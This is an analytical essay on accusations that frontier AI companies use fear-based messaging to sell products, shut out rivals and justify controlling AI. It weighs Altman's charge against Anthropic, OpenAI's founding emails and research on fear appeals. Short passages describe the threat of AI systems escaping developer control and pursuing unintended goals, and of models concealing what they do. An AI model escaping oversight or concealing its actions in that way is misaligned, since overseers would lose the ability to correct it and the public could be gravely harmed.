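# Fear-based messaging by AI companies and the case for their control of frontier AI

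## What the companies are accused of

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often warn that those systems could do great harm, and critics accuse them of using the warnings to their own advantage. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a version of this accusation against a competitor in April 2026, on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. If they want control for themselves, on the grounds that they are the trustworthy ones, he said, "fear-based marketing" is probably the most effective way to justify it.

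The competitor was Anthropic, which Dario Amodei founded after leaving OpenAI and which he presents as the more safety-minded of the two. Earlier that month Anthropic had declined to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* and HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian account of Business Insider's coverage, link the remark to that decision. According to HotNews.ro, only 11 organisations got access, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, announces that he was about to drop it, and then offers a shelter for $100 million to the customers he chooses to accept. In his comparison the $100 million is a price, but Platformer's *Why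 Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gives it as the value of the usage credits Anthropic was giving participants. Free credits are also an ordinary way of winning customers, however.

Altman conceded that some of the reasons for keeping AI in fewer hands are real and that there will be legitimate worries about safety. He also expected very dangerous models that companies would have to release in different ways, and said only that OpenAI would lean towards wider release. He was therefore objecting to the use of fear to support a claim to control, and he left open how much of the fear was justified.

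He had an obvious stake, since OpenAI sells competing products and within weeks was offering a restricted model of its own. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. One source put the model roughly on a par with Mythos. He also had a personal grievance. In the same interview, he suggested that the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI had not helped in the period before an attack on his home.

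Altman had also spoken about the dangers of AI himself. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes his 2015 prediction that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", with great companies created in the meantime. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that he has signed letters about human extinction and told Congress that AI needs regulation. In April 2026, the month of the podcast, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports. He is therefore an inconsistent witness who has a stake in the matter, but this has no bearing on whether he was right about Anthropic.

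### The companies, their models and the dangers

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts step by step while processing huge amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them.

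The warnings concern three dangers. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a capable model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. OpenAI cited this danger in February 2019 when it withheld the trained version of GPT-2, a text generator that was modest by later standards. The second is loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. In its extreme form this is an existential risk, in which humanity is destroyed or permanently and severely disempowered. (Some writers also use the phrase for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.) The third is mass unemployment, which Amodei has repeatedly warned about.

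These dangers have different implications for who should hold the technology. Choosing customers carefully directly addresses misuse. It does much less about loss of control, since a system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even in the developer's own data centre. It also does little about unemployment, which would come from the product working as intended for paying customers. A warning about jobs is also the closest to an ordinary sales claim, because an employer may want to buy a system that can do an employee's work.

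Developers have less control over open-weight models than over closed ones. When a model is closed, users send their requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse or record a request or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them elsewhere. The developer can then no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and a user with some technical skill can retrain it to drop its refusals. People who fear misuse will see this as a serious loss, while those who fear a concentration of power in a few companies may see it as the model's main advantage. Arguments about danger also have commercial consequences, since restricting open weights helps companies that sell access to closed models, and leaving them unrestricted helps companies whose business depends on free models.

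### Warnings, fear appeals, hype and FUD

A warning describes a possible harm so that people can avoid it or prepare for it. A fear appeal describes a threat and also recommends a response, in order to change what the audience does. Many fear appeals are respectable, such as those common in public-health campaigns against smoking. Hype exaggerates what a product can do or soon will do. A statement can be more than one of these. For example, "Our model can defeat most corporate security, so let us decide who uses it" is both a warning and a fear appeal, and it is also hype if the model cannot defeat most corporate security.

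Gene Amdahl, an engineer who left IBM and set up a rival computer company, used the phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" (FUD) in the 1970s for what IBM's sales staff instilled in customers who were considering his machines. *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) quotes him by way of a 2002 text on computer marketing and traces the tactic forward to "vapourware", the announcement of superior future products to stop customers from buying a competitor's present one. The owners of DR-DOS, an operating system that competed with Microsoft's, accused Microsoft of both practices in 1996, and Microsoft eventually paid an estimated $275 million to settle. In Kherroubi Garcia's view, AI companies have now added to the tactic by stressing the danger of their own products.

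IBM's customers could escape their doubts by buying from IBM. Fear of a company's own product gives a customer no such reason to buy, unless the customer also believes that the technology is coming anyway and that this company will handle it best. The evidence also differs. In the DR-DOS dispute, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives had admitted in internal memos that the competing product was superior. Kherroubi Garcia's case against the AI companies rests on their public announcements. He counts among these the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that sells no model.

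### Four charges

That letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and raised suspicions about motives. *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column published the same week, argued that the start-ups selling AI wanted their audience to be afraid. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, later made accusations of their own. People who make such accusations often conflate four claims about how talk of danger benefits the companies, although the claims involve different audiences and require different evidence.

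**Warnings of danger help sell the product.** Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end the human species. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes, noting that both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock-market listings. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, a guide to the disputes among people who work on AI risk, add that such warnings also help companies recruit, because work on a world-changing technology sounds important.

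If this charge is right, companies should dwell on dangers that imply their products are powerful and say little about those that imply poor quality, such as invented facts. The warnings should cluster around launches and funding rounds and, most importantly, should make the people who hear them more willing to buy or invest. Serazio's own research does not fit well with a simple version of the idea. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to choose reassurance when they pay to address the general public. Warnings of danger may still impress investors, corporate buyers or recruits. In April, Altman called Anthropic's approach incredible marketing. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that by August, however, he was complaining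 that years of talk about extinction and lost jobs had made AI look terrifying.

**Danger distracts from present harms.** According to this charge, legislatures that spend time on human extinction have less time for copyright, surveillance, privacy and low pay. Bristow and colleagues describe a related advantage for a company, which can appear to call for regulation while steering it away from "lesser" technologies that pose no threat to the species. Those may include most of what it sells. If the charge is right, coverage, funding and legislation on present harms should shrink as talk of extinction grows, and companies should welcome hearings on remote dangers while resisting rules about the data they use now. Evidence that attention to both kinds of harm rises together would weaken the charge. The same guide acknowledges that people dispute whether the two compete at all. The charge also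 fits some warnings badly, since an executive who talks about imminent cyberattacks or layoffs is drawing attention to harms that his own products may soon cause.

**Warnings of danger keep competitors out.** The accusation is that alarming the government leads to licences, audits and reporting duties that only large companies can afford. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the newsletter of the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, likewise holds that some developers have direct incentives to create fear. If the charge is correct, frontier developers should lobby for rules with high fixed costs, oppose exemptions for small firms and press for limits on open-weight models. A company that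 supported a law binding only the largest developers, itself included, would be doing the opposite.

One accusation is that AI companies stress the danger of AI to justify controlling it themselves. Altman made this charge on Core Memory. Bristow and colleagues record an earlier version, in which the message to regulators is that they should be terrified and that "only we can help you". Kherroubi Garcia likewise thinks the aim is to present the innovator as the only entity fit to lead the design and even the regulation of such tools. On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) makes a cultural version of the point based on the model's name, since a mythos, in the old Greek sense, was a story that people received without verifying it. A product name is weak evidence, but outsiders can test the model to check the underlying complaint that they have to take the company's word.

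What would support the control charge is a pattern in which warnings come with arrangements that leave the speaker in charge. The company picks the users, sets the conditions and judges its own compliance, and it resists proposals that would give those decisions to a regulator, a court or an independent auditor. Willing acceptance of an outside body with the power to block a release would count heavily against it. Requests for trust are weak evidence either way, because nearly everyone in the industry makes them. When an Axios interviewer asked Altman in April 2026 why people should trust him, he answered that it was "incredibly important that people building AI are high integrity, trustworthy people", and then added that nobody should have to trust a single person with every decision. (The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*, a partisan account, quotes the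 exchange at length.)

Writers often fold the control charge into the competitor charge, and the two overlap. But a company that gives up revenue to keep a model to itself gains control without an obvious market advantage, and a licensing scheme run by an independent regulator can ruin small firms without giving their larger competitors control. Other charges are harder to reconcile. Under the distraction charge, companies use fear to avoid regulation, while under the competitor charge they use it to obtain regulation. A critic can say that companies want weak rules or rules they write themselves, but that is a more specific claim and needs its own evidence. Executives also sometimes pass up the chance to frighten people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech...*, reproduces a Fox News interview in which the presenter asked Altman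 about AI taking over and he played the idea down. One interview is weak evidence, and a company may say different things to viewers and to senators, but a company with a settled policy of spreading fear would be unlikely to pass up that opportunity.

### Accuracy, sincerity and benefit

Much of the argument goes wrong because people mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A warning's accuracy depends on the technology, its sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, and who benefits from it depends on how audiences, markets and governments react. The invented cases below show how the answers can vary.

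| Invented case | Accurate? | Sincere? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, says so in alarm and delays the launch. Orders for its security service double. | Yes | Yes | The developer, and hospitals that repair their systems in time |
| An executive who privately thinks his model harmless tells investors that it could shut down a power grid. Independent testers later find that it can. | Yes | No | The company and, by luck, the grid's operators |
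| A founder is certain that her model will escape human control within a year. She cancels a profitable launch. Later study shows that the model never had the abilities she feared. | No | Yes | Her competitors |
| An executive rightly fears that criminals will use AI to make poisons. She asks for a licence that only four companies can afford, hers among them. | Yes | Yes | The four companies, and perhaps the public |
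| A company that gives its model away tells legislators, in good faith, that talk of danger is a competitor's sales trick. A criminal then uses the model in a serious attack. | No (its reassurance is false) | Yes | The company, until the attack |

In the hospital case, both the higher sales and the danger are real, so a critic who points to the sales has only given a reason to check the claim. In the power-grid case, exposing the executive as a cynic would leave the grid just as vulnerable. The founder who gives up her launch deserves credit for honesty, but her sacrifice doesn't show whether her model could escape. If she had warned of a one-in-ten chance, a year without incident would not have proved her wrong, which is one reason it is so hard to judge the accuracy of warnings about rare catastrophes. The free-model case shows that reassurance can be profitable too, so a speaker who profits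 from calm needs the same checking.

The licence case is the most useful for the charge about control. A fear appeal has two parts, the threat and the recommended response, and the threat can be real while the response is self-serving or mistaken. Even if the poison threat is genuine, a less burdensome rule might have stopped the criminals equally well.

A warning can also benefit AI companies without being intended to. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that Coxon's is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Bristow and colleagues similarly think that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests when they discuss existential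 risk, and they observe that media companies also gain because alarming stories attract readers. All of that may be true, but once the charge covers a man who has quit the company and is pleading with the industry to stop, it is no longer about motive. Testing it requires finding out how his words affect customers and investors.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) addresses three of the charges (hype, distraction and regulatory capture) and calls all of them clearly false. He argues mainly that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies. If both points are true, they are good evidence that the executives are sincere and some evidence that their warnings are accurate, and they badly weaken the claim that executives invented the danger to profit from it. They do much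 less to answer Altman's charge. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also sincerely believe that she is the safest person to build it, and her honesty about the danger gives other people no particular reason to accept her judgement of herself.

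## The argument that careful companies should build dangerous AI

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and they set up organisations to build it. The careful-developer argument is their reason for doing so. People who use it seldom write out every step, but it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI is coming, whatever any one group decides.
2. It is dangerous.
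3. Who builds it first affects how well things go.
4. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise build it.
5. We should therefore be among the first to build it.

Any other group that is more careful than the likely alternatives can reach the same conclusion, so the argument supports having several careful companies. The claim that "only we should build it" needs further premises. The speaker has to be the most careful builder, since being better than average would not justify shutting out someone better still. Each additional builder, even a careful one, has to add more danger than it removes, and there has to be an acceptable way to stop everyone else. One company's unrivalled power also has to be less dangerous than the competition it replaces, which people will find hard to accept if they fear AI partly because of what powerful people would do with it. Even if all these premises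 hold, the speaker still has to explain why the single builder should be a company and not a public body.

A careful company does not necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe by joining the race to build dangerous AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four companies are equally likely to build the decisive system first, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The overall risk is 5 per cent. If a fifth company joins with a risk of only 1 per cent and the same chance of being first, the overall risk falls to 4.2 per cent. But if the added competition makes the other four hurry, raising their risk to 6 per cent each, the overall risk returns to 5 per cent, the same as before the fifth company joined.

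If every company's system is dangerous, including those that come later, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18.5 per cent with four companies and 19.4 per cent with five. In that case, a careful company helps only if it replaces a careless one or changes how the others behave.

### From Google to China

Altman put the argument to Elon Musk by email on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and a reader's compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, reproduces it. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investment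 firm he then ran, with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. He also promised to support all regulation.

He gave no reason to think that someone other than Google would be more careful. Musk gave one the following February, when he complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* instead presents OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of AI development for profit. Non-profit status offers some protection against greed but little against domination by whoever controls the non-profit.

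In June 2015 Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should govern the project. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this was unclear. Altman also wanted to hold back a letter on AI regulation until the project was under way, and then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. This is close to what the control charge predicts, since the people raising the alarm would also have made the decisions. But it was only a proposal, and by November Altman instead planned a board on which he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would elect two outsiders.

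Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote his best-known email on 2 January 2016. A critic had written to Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger, and had linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, by Alexander, who now defends the companies' sincerity. Sutskever partly agreed. He argued that if AI at some stage improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes" but become "less open" as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup".

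OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a March blog post to show that Musk had agreed to secrecy, but left the remark about recruitment out of the main text. Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. On Sutskever's account, the 2016 plan was to be open out of self-interest and later become secretive for safety. But when OpenAI withheld the technical details of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became more capable.

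OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". By then it saw the threat as a race in general, and it feared that the late stages would be run "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. These commitments are incompatible with the view that only OpenAI should build AGI.

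Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) likewise names no single villain. The company's founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. They conceded that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". The danger they described was a race in which companies or countries deploy systems that nobody can trust. Their main reason for building powerful systems themselves was that serious safety work needs the most capable models, so an organisation devoted to safety has to have them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI similarly said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models. They could get it without building the models themselves, but they would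 then depend on another developer's permission.

In a Washington Post opinion article in July 2024, Altman named a different opponent, authoritarian governments such as those of China and Russia. He argued that the choice was between AI developed by the United States and its allies to spread its benefits and an authoritarian version that would entrench those governments' power. He called for better security, much more computing infrastructure, export rules and international norms. The "we" in his argument now meant a group of countries, though American companies would build the AI.

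China had come up in OpenAI's private discussions long before. A second set of emails, released in December 2024, includes one from July 2017 in which Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI plans and suggested that they were perhaps "another reason to change course" (OpenAI, 2024). Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually a government project. The Chinese threat was therefore an argument for becoming a business seven years before it was an argument for public policy. The threats Altman warned of in 2015 and 2024 may both be real, but each time the response he recommended included more AI development by Altman himself.

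### Huang's charge against Amodei

At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had called for transparency rules that would bind every developer, including Anthropic. Amodei later called Huang's accusation an outrageous lie.

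Anthropic's publications up to then support the denial. *Core views* argues for Anthropic's existence, but not that others should stop. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also objected to AI leaders who talk about the post-AGI world like prophets, as if it were "their mission to single-handedly bring it about", and called such thinking dangerous. He did want to shut some builders out, since the same essay proposed that a coalition of democracies keep advanced chips from its adversaries. That would reduce sales at Huang's company, Nvidia, which also does better when more organisations build AI, so Huang had his own reasons to dislike Amodei's position.

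A weaker version of the charge still holds, because Anthropic was asking the public to believe that it compared favourably with its competitors, and much of the evidence for this was Anthropic's own account.

Of these texts, a January 2018 message to Musk from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman comes closest to claiming that only OpenAI could make AI safe. Brockman wrote that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. Musk was a funder who was threatening to leave, which may explain some of Brockman's confidence. The three years ended in early 2021, and the problem is still unsolved. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, and that no AI lab "can ensure a good future alone".

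OpenAI's founders had already quarrelled over one-man control. In a September 2017 email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They saw that an argument against letting Google win does not establish who should win instead. If Musk feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the chief of Google's DeepMind, they wrote, it made no sense to design a company in which he could become a dictator himself.

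### What can go wrong with each premise

A prediction that AI is coming anyway is partly a prediction about what the people who believe it will do. Altman's belief helped produce OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind for researchers and raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each the day after it launched. People who left OpenAI started Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. All of them joined a race they had said they feared. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had gone to Tesla, warned Musk of a related problem. He said OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it published its work but lacked the money to compete, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

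Altman's defenders can answer that Google was far ahead and would not have stopped if he had stayed out. Karpathy noted that Google had 83 papers in that year's figures for a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 for each of the top American universities. I find no reason in the emails to doubt that. But this shows only that no single company could have prevented AI. Several companies acting together, or a government, might have had more effect. It also doesn't show how soon AI would have come. A delay of a few years would be valuable if researchers and legislators used it.

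The careful-developer argument works best if AI is seriously dangerous but skilled and conscientious people can manage the danger. If AI is not very dangerous, it matters much less who builds it. If it is so dangerous that even careful developers would lose control of it, their care does not help and another builder adds another threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, holds roughly this last view and wants an international halt or strict limits. The view that the danger is serious but manageable may be correct, but it is also the one that best suits skilled people who want to build AI. Anthropic answered in *Core views* that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is, and that if it turned out to be close to insoluble, the company's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

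Being among the first helps only if a careful company's lead affects what the others do. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objects that the company did not explain this. He asks whether other labs would take any notice of safety research it publishes, and why. The usual reply is that only a company at the frontier can set standards that customers, employees and governments then expect of its competitors. That is plausible, but the company's visibility can also push competitors to move faster. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer can reverse the argument's conclusion, as in the example with invented numbers above.

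Outsiders have no good way to check whether a company is more careful than the alternatives, and even colleagues can struggle to tell. In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing that frontier. The critic's evidence is largely about impressions, and people may have heard a firmer promise than anyone made. But outsiders cannot rely on an understanding as a safeguard if they cannot establish what was promised.

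Commercial pressure can also make an initially careful company less careful. Matuschak also complains that everyone involved in Anthropic will face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that *Core views* does not discuss them. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to feeling such incentives in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. They wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk on control.

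A company can try to bind itself in advance. OpenAI once pointed to two such restraints, its Charter's promise to assist a safer project and a cap on what its shareholders could earn. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Altman's new principles of April 2026 contain no promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. But the terms were always loose, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether another project shared its values and was close enough to success. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

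The best defence of the companies is that the frontier costs too much for anyone to stay there without investors. By OpenAI's account, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, yet Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. That gap gave OpenAI a reason other than greed to change its structure. But relying on investors also brings commercial pressure, and a company that claims to be unusually careful should expect to be asked how it will resist that pressure.

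All these replies rest on the claim that abstaining would leave the field to people who care less. The claim is strong when an individual makes it, because if a conscientious engineer resigns, her replacement may be worse and the model will still be built. But a company has options besides building and abstaining. It can build more slowly, hold back a model or support rules that would also slow its competitors. The argument can also justify competing indefinitely, because someone less careful is nearly always close behind. The Charter's promise mattered because OpenAI was trying to say in advance when the argument would become a reason to stop competing, and the new principles have nothing to replace it.

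### How forecasts make a company look necessary

Some social scientists study what the argument does for the people who make it, rather than whether it is sound. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In this literature, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of a desirable future that institutions promote and that comes to seem natural. Barkett finds that both writers use four techniques. They deny being prophets but still make prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit to risks without changing their forecasts, and make their companies seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them.

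The last of these bears most directly on the careful-developer argument. Altman writes that "we" have worked out how to turn sand into computer chips and chips into AI, where "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people in his industry. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Barkett argues that if only powerful AI can bring about a future of cured diseases, readers will infer that the companies building it are indispensable without being told, and critics will have to explain why they would let the sick go on suffering.

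But these essays are mainly hopeful, so they are poor evidence about fear. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) deals with fear more directly in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines "deep hype" as promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and vague for anyone to check now. He uses statements and documents from leading figures in AI to sort the uncertainties that sustain this hype into nine kinds, from what AGI means to whether humanity survives it. He argues that talk of existential risk lets technology leaders appear as "ethical guards of the AI future". One of his examples is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and financial system for a world changed by AI, so Altman would profit from both the problem and its remedy.

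Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how he chose the statements in his paper, so readers cannot tell how many others would have supported the opposite conclusion. He treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is disputed. If he is wrong, some of what he calls fiction is forecasting. He also says that the March 2023 pause letter came six days after a Senate hearing that actually took place in May, and that the two together set off a wave of media coverage.

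Barkett is more careful about the limits of his study, which covered only two texts and did not examine how readers responded to them. He suggests that the companies' position pulls their leaders towards this kind of writing, but he does not compare them with a company in the same position that writes differently. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute that concentrates on AI's present harms. They conclude that all three camps tend to treat the course of AI as fixed. The two institutes do not sell frontier models, so a sense of inevitability is not by itself a sign of commercial interest.

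Neither Barkett nor Belsunces Gonçalves can establish motive from published words, because an honest executive and a cynical one could have written the same essay. Barkett accepts this and says the contradiction he finds in Amodei's essay is not evidence of bad faith. Private messages are better evidence, although the writers were often trying to persuade one another. In the same 2018 email to Musk, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed what OpenAI had to do to keep it. One item was to put more effort into safety and not treat it as the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. Another was to give governments policy advice they could trust, since they mistrusted what companies told them. He plainly saw a reputation for care as a competitive advantage, but he also wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" in the same list.

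## What warnings do to customers, investors and the public

Researchers can measure how AI executives' warnings affect the people who hear them, whatever the executives intend. If talk of danger benefits the companies, it should affect what customers buy, what investors pay or whom the public wants in charge of AI. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and their results suggest where to look for such effects.

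### When frightening messages work

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used accounts of how people respond to warnings. In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. She ignores the message if the threat seems small. Otherwise she considers whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out, which Witte calls perceived efficacy. People who think they can do something tend to act against the danger, while those who think they can't tend to act against the fear, by avoiding the subject, doubting the message or resenting the speaker. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, calls these reactions danger control and fear control.

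Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with a milder message or none. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message included advice on how people could protect themselves. Messages without that advice also had a positive effect, which fits Witte's model poorly.

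Researchers still disagree about how useful these messages are. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while some researchers think they work only in very rare cases. The messages seem to change attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus. Such messages can also backfire. In an experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

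When an AI company warns about AI, it often recommends a response that involves the company, such as using its model, working for it or supporting the rules it proposes. Under Witte's model, this should work better on some audiences than on others. A hospital's head of security who hears that AI will soon find the security flaws in her network faces a serious threat, but she has a practical response: she can apply for access to the model and repair the flaws first. A member of the public who hears that AI might kill everyone has nothing comparable to do. On Witte's account, many such people will protect themselves by dismissing the warning. Calling it marketing is a convenient way to do that, though it may also be true.

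Health agencies don't create the diseases they warn about, so the health research also provides little evidence of how people react when the speaker is the source of the threat. The experiments usually offer one response, such as vaccination, whereas someone frightened by Anthropic can buy from Anthropic or a competitor, refuse to use AI, or vote for someone who promises to restrict it.

### Whether danger makes people buy

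The best-known experimental evidence that warnings can attract people comes from television. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (Bushman and Stack, 1996) tested whether warning labels make violent programmes more appealing, because people resent limits on their choices and want what is kept from them, or less appealing, because the programmes seem harmful. Participants read descriptions of programmes, with or without a warning label, and rated how much they wanted to watch them. The labels made violent programmes more attractive.

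This applies only partly to AI. A restricted release such as that of Claude Mythos Preview combines a warning with an obstacle, and probably made some of the excluded organisations want the model more. But a violence warning also describes what fans of violent films are looking for. They risk only an evening and don't have to justify their choice to anyone. A company that buys AI commits a budget and may have to satisfy its lawyers and security staff, who have a reason to refuse the purchase if a developer says its model might conceal what it is doing. Wanting a model is also different from buying it. The vaccination review cites a meta-analysis of emotional advertising that found stronger effects on people's opinions of a brand than on their intention to buy it.

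Serazio bases his case that doom sells on the industry's costs and its need for customers. This is a plausible guess, but he doesn't measure how buyers respond to warnings. Researchers could test this directly by giving purchasing managers the same description of an AI product, adding a warning for a randomly chosen half, and asking how capable they think the product is and what they would pay for it. The experiment should also vary the warning, since a warning about criminals implies that the tool is powerful, while one about loss of control implies that it is unreliable.

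Warnings could also help sales in a second way, which critics often confuse with the first. They may persuade customers that AI is powerful, or that a careful supplier is worth paying for. The first effect would help every company that sells AI, even those that never mention danger. The second would help only companies with a reputation for care. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, based on Associated Press reporting, describes enormous risk combined with enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and adds that the company courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety. Anthropic made a similar point in a draft of its stock-market prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, where it wrote that it believed the market would reward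 trustworthy AI. This is a claim about reliability, which companies that sell brakes or locks could also make without being called cynical.

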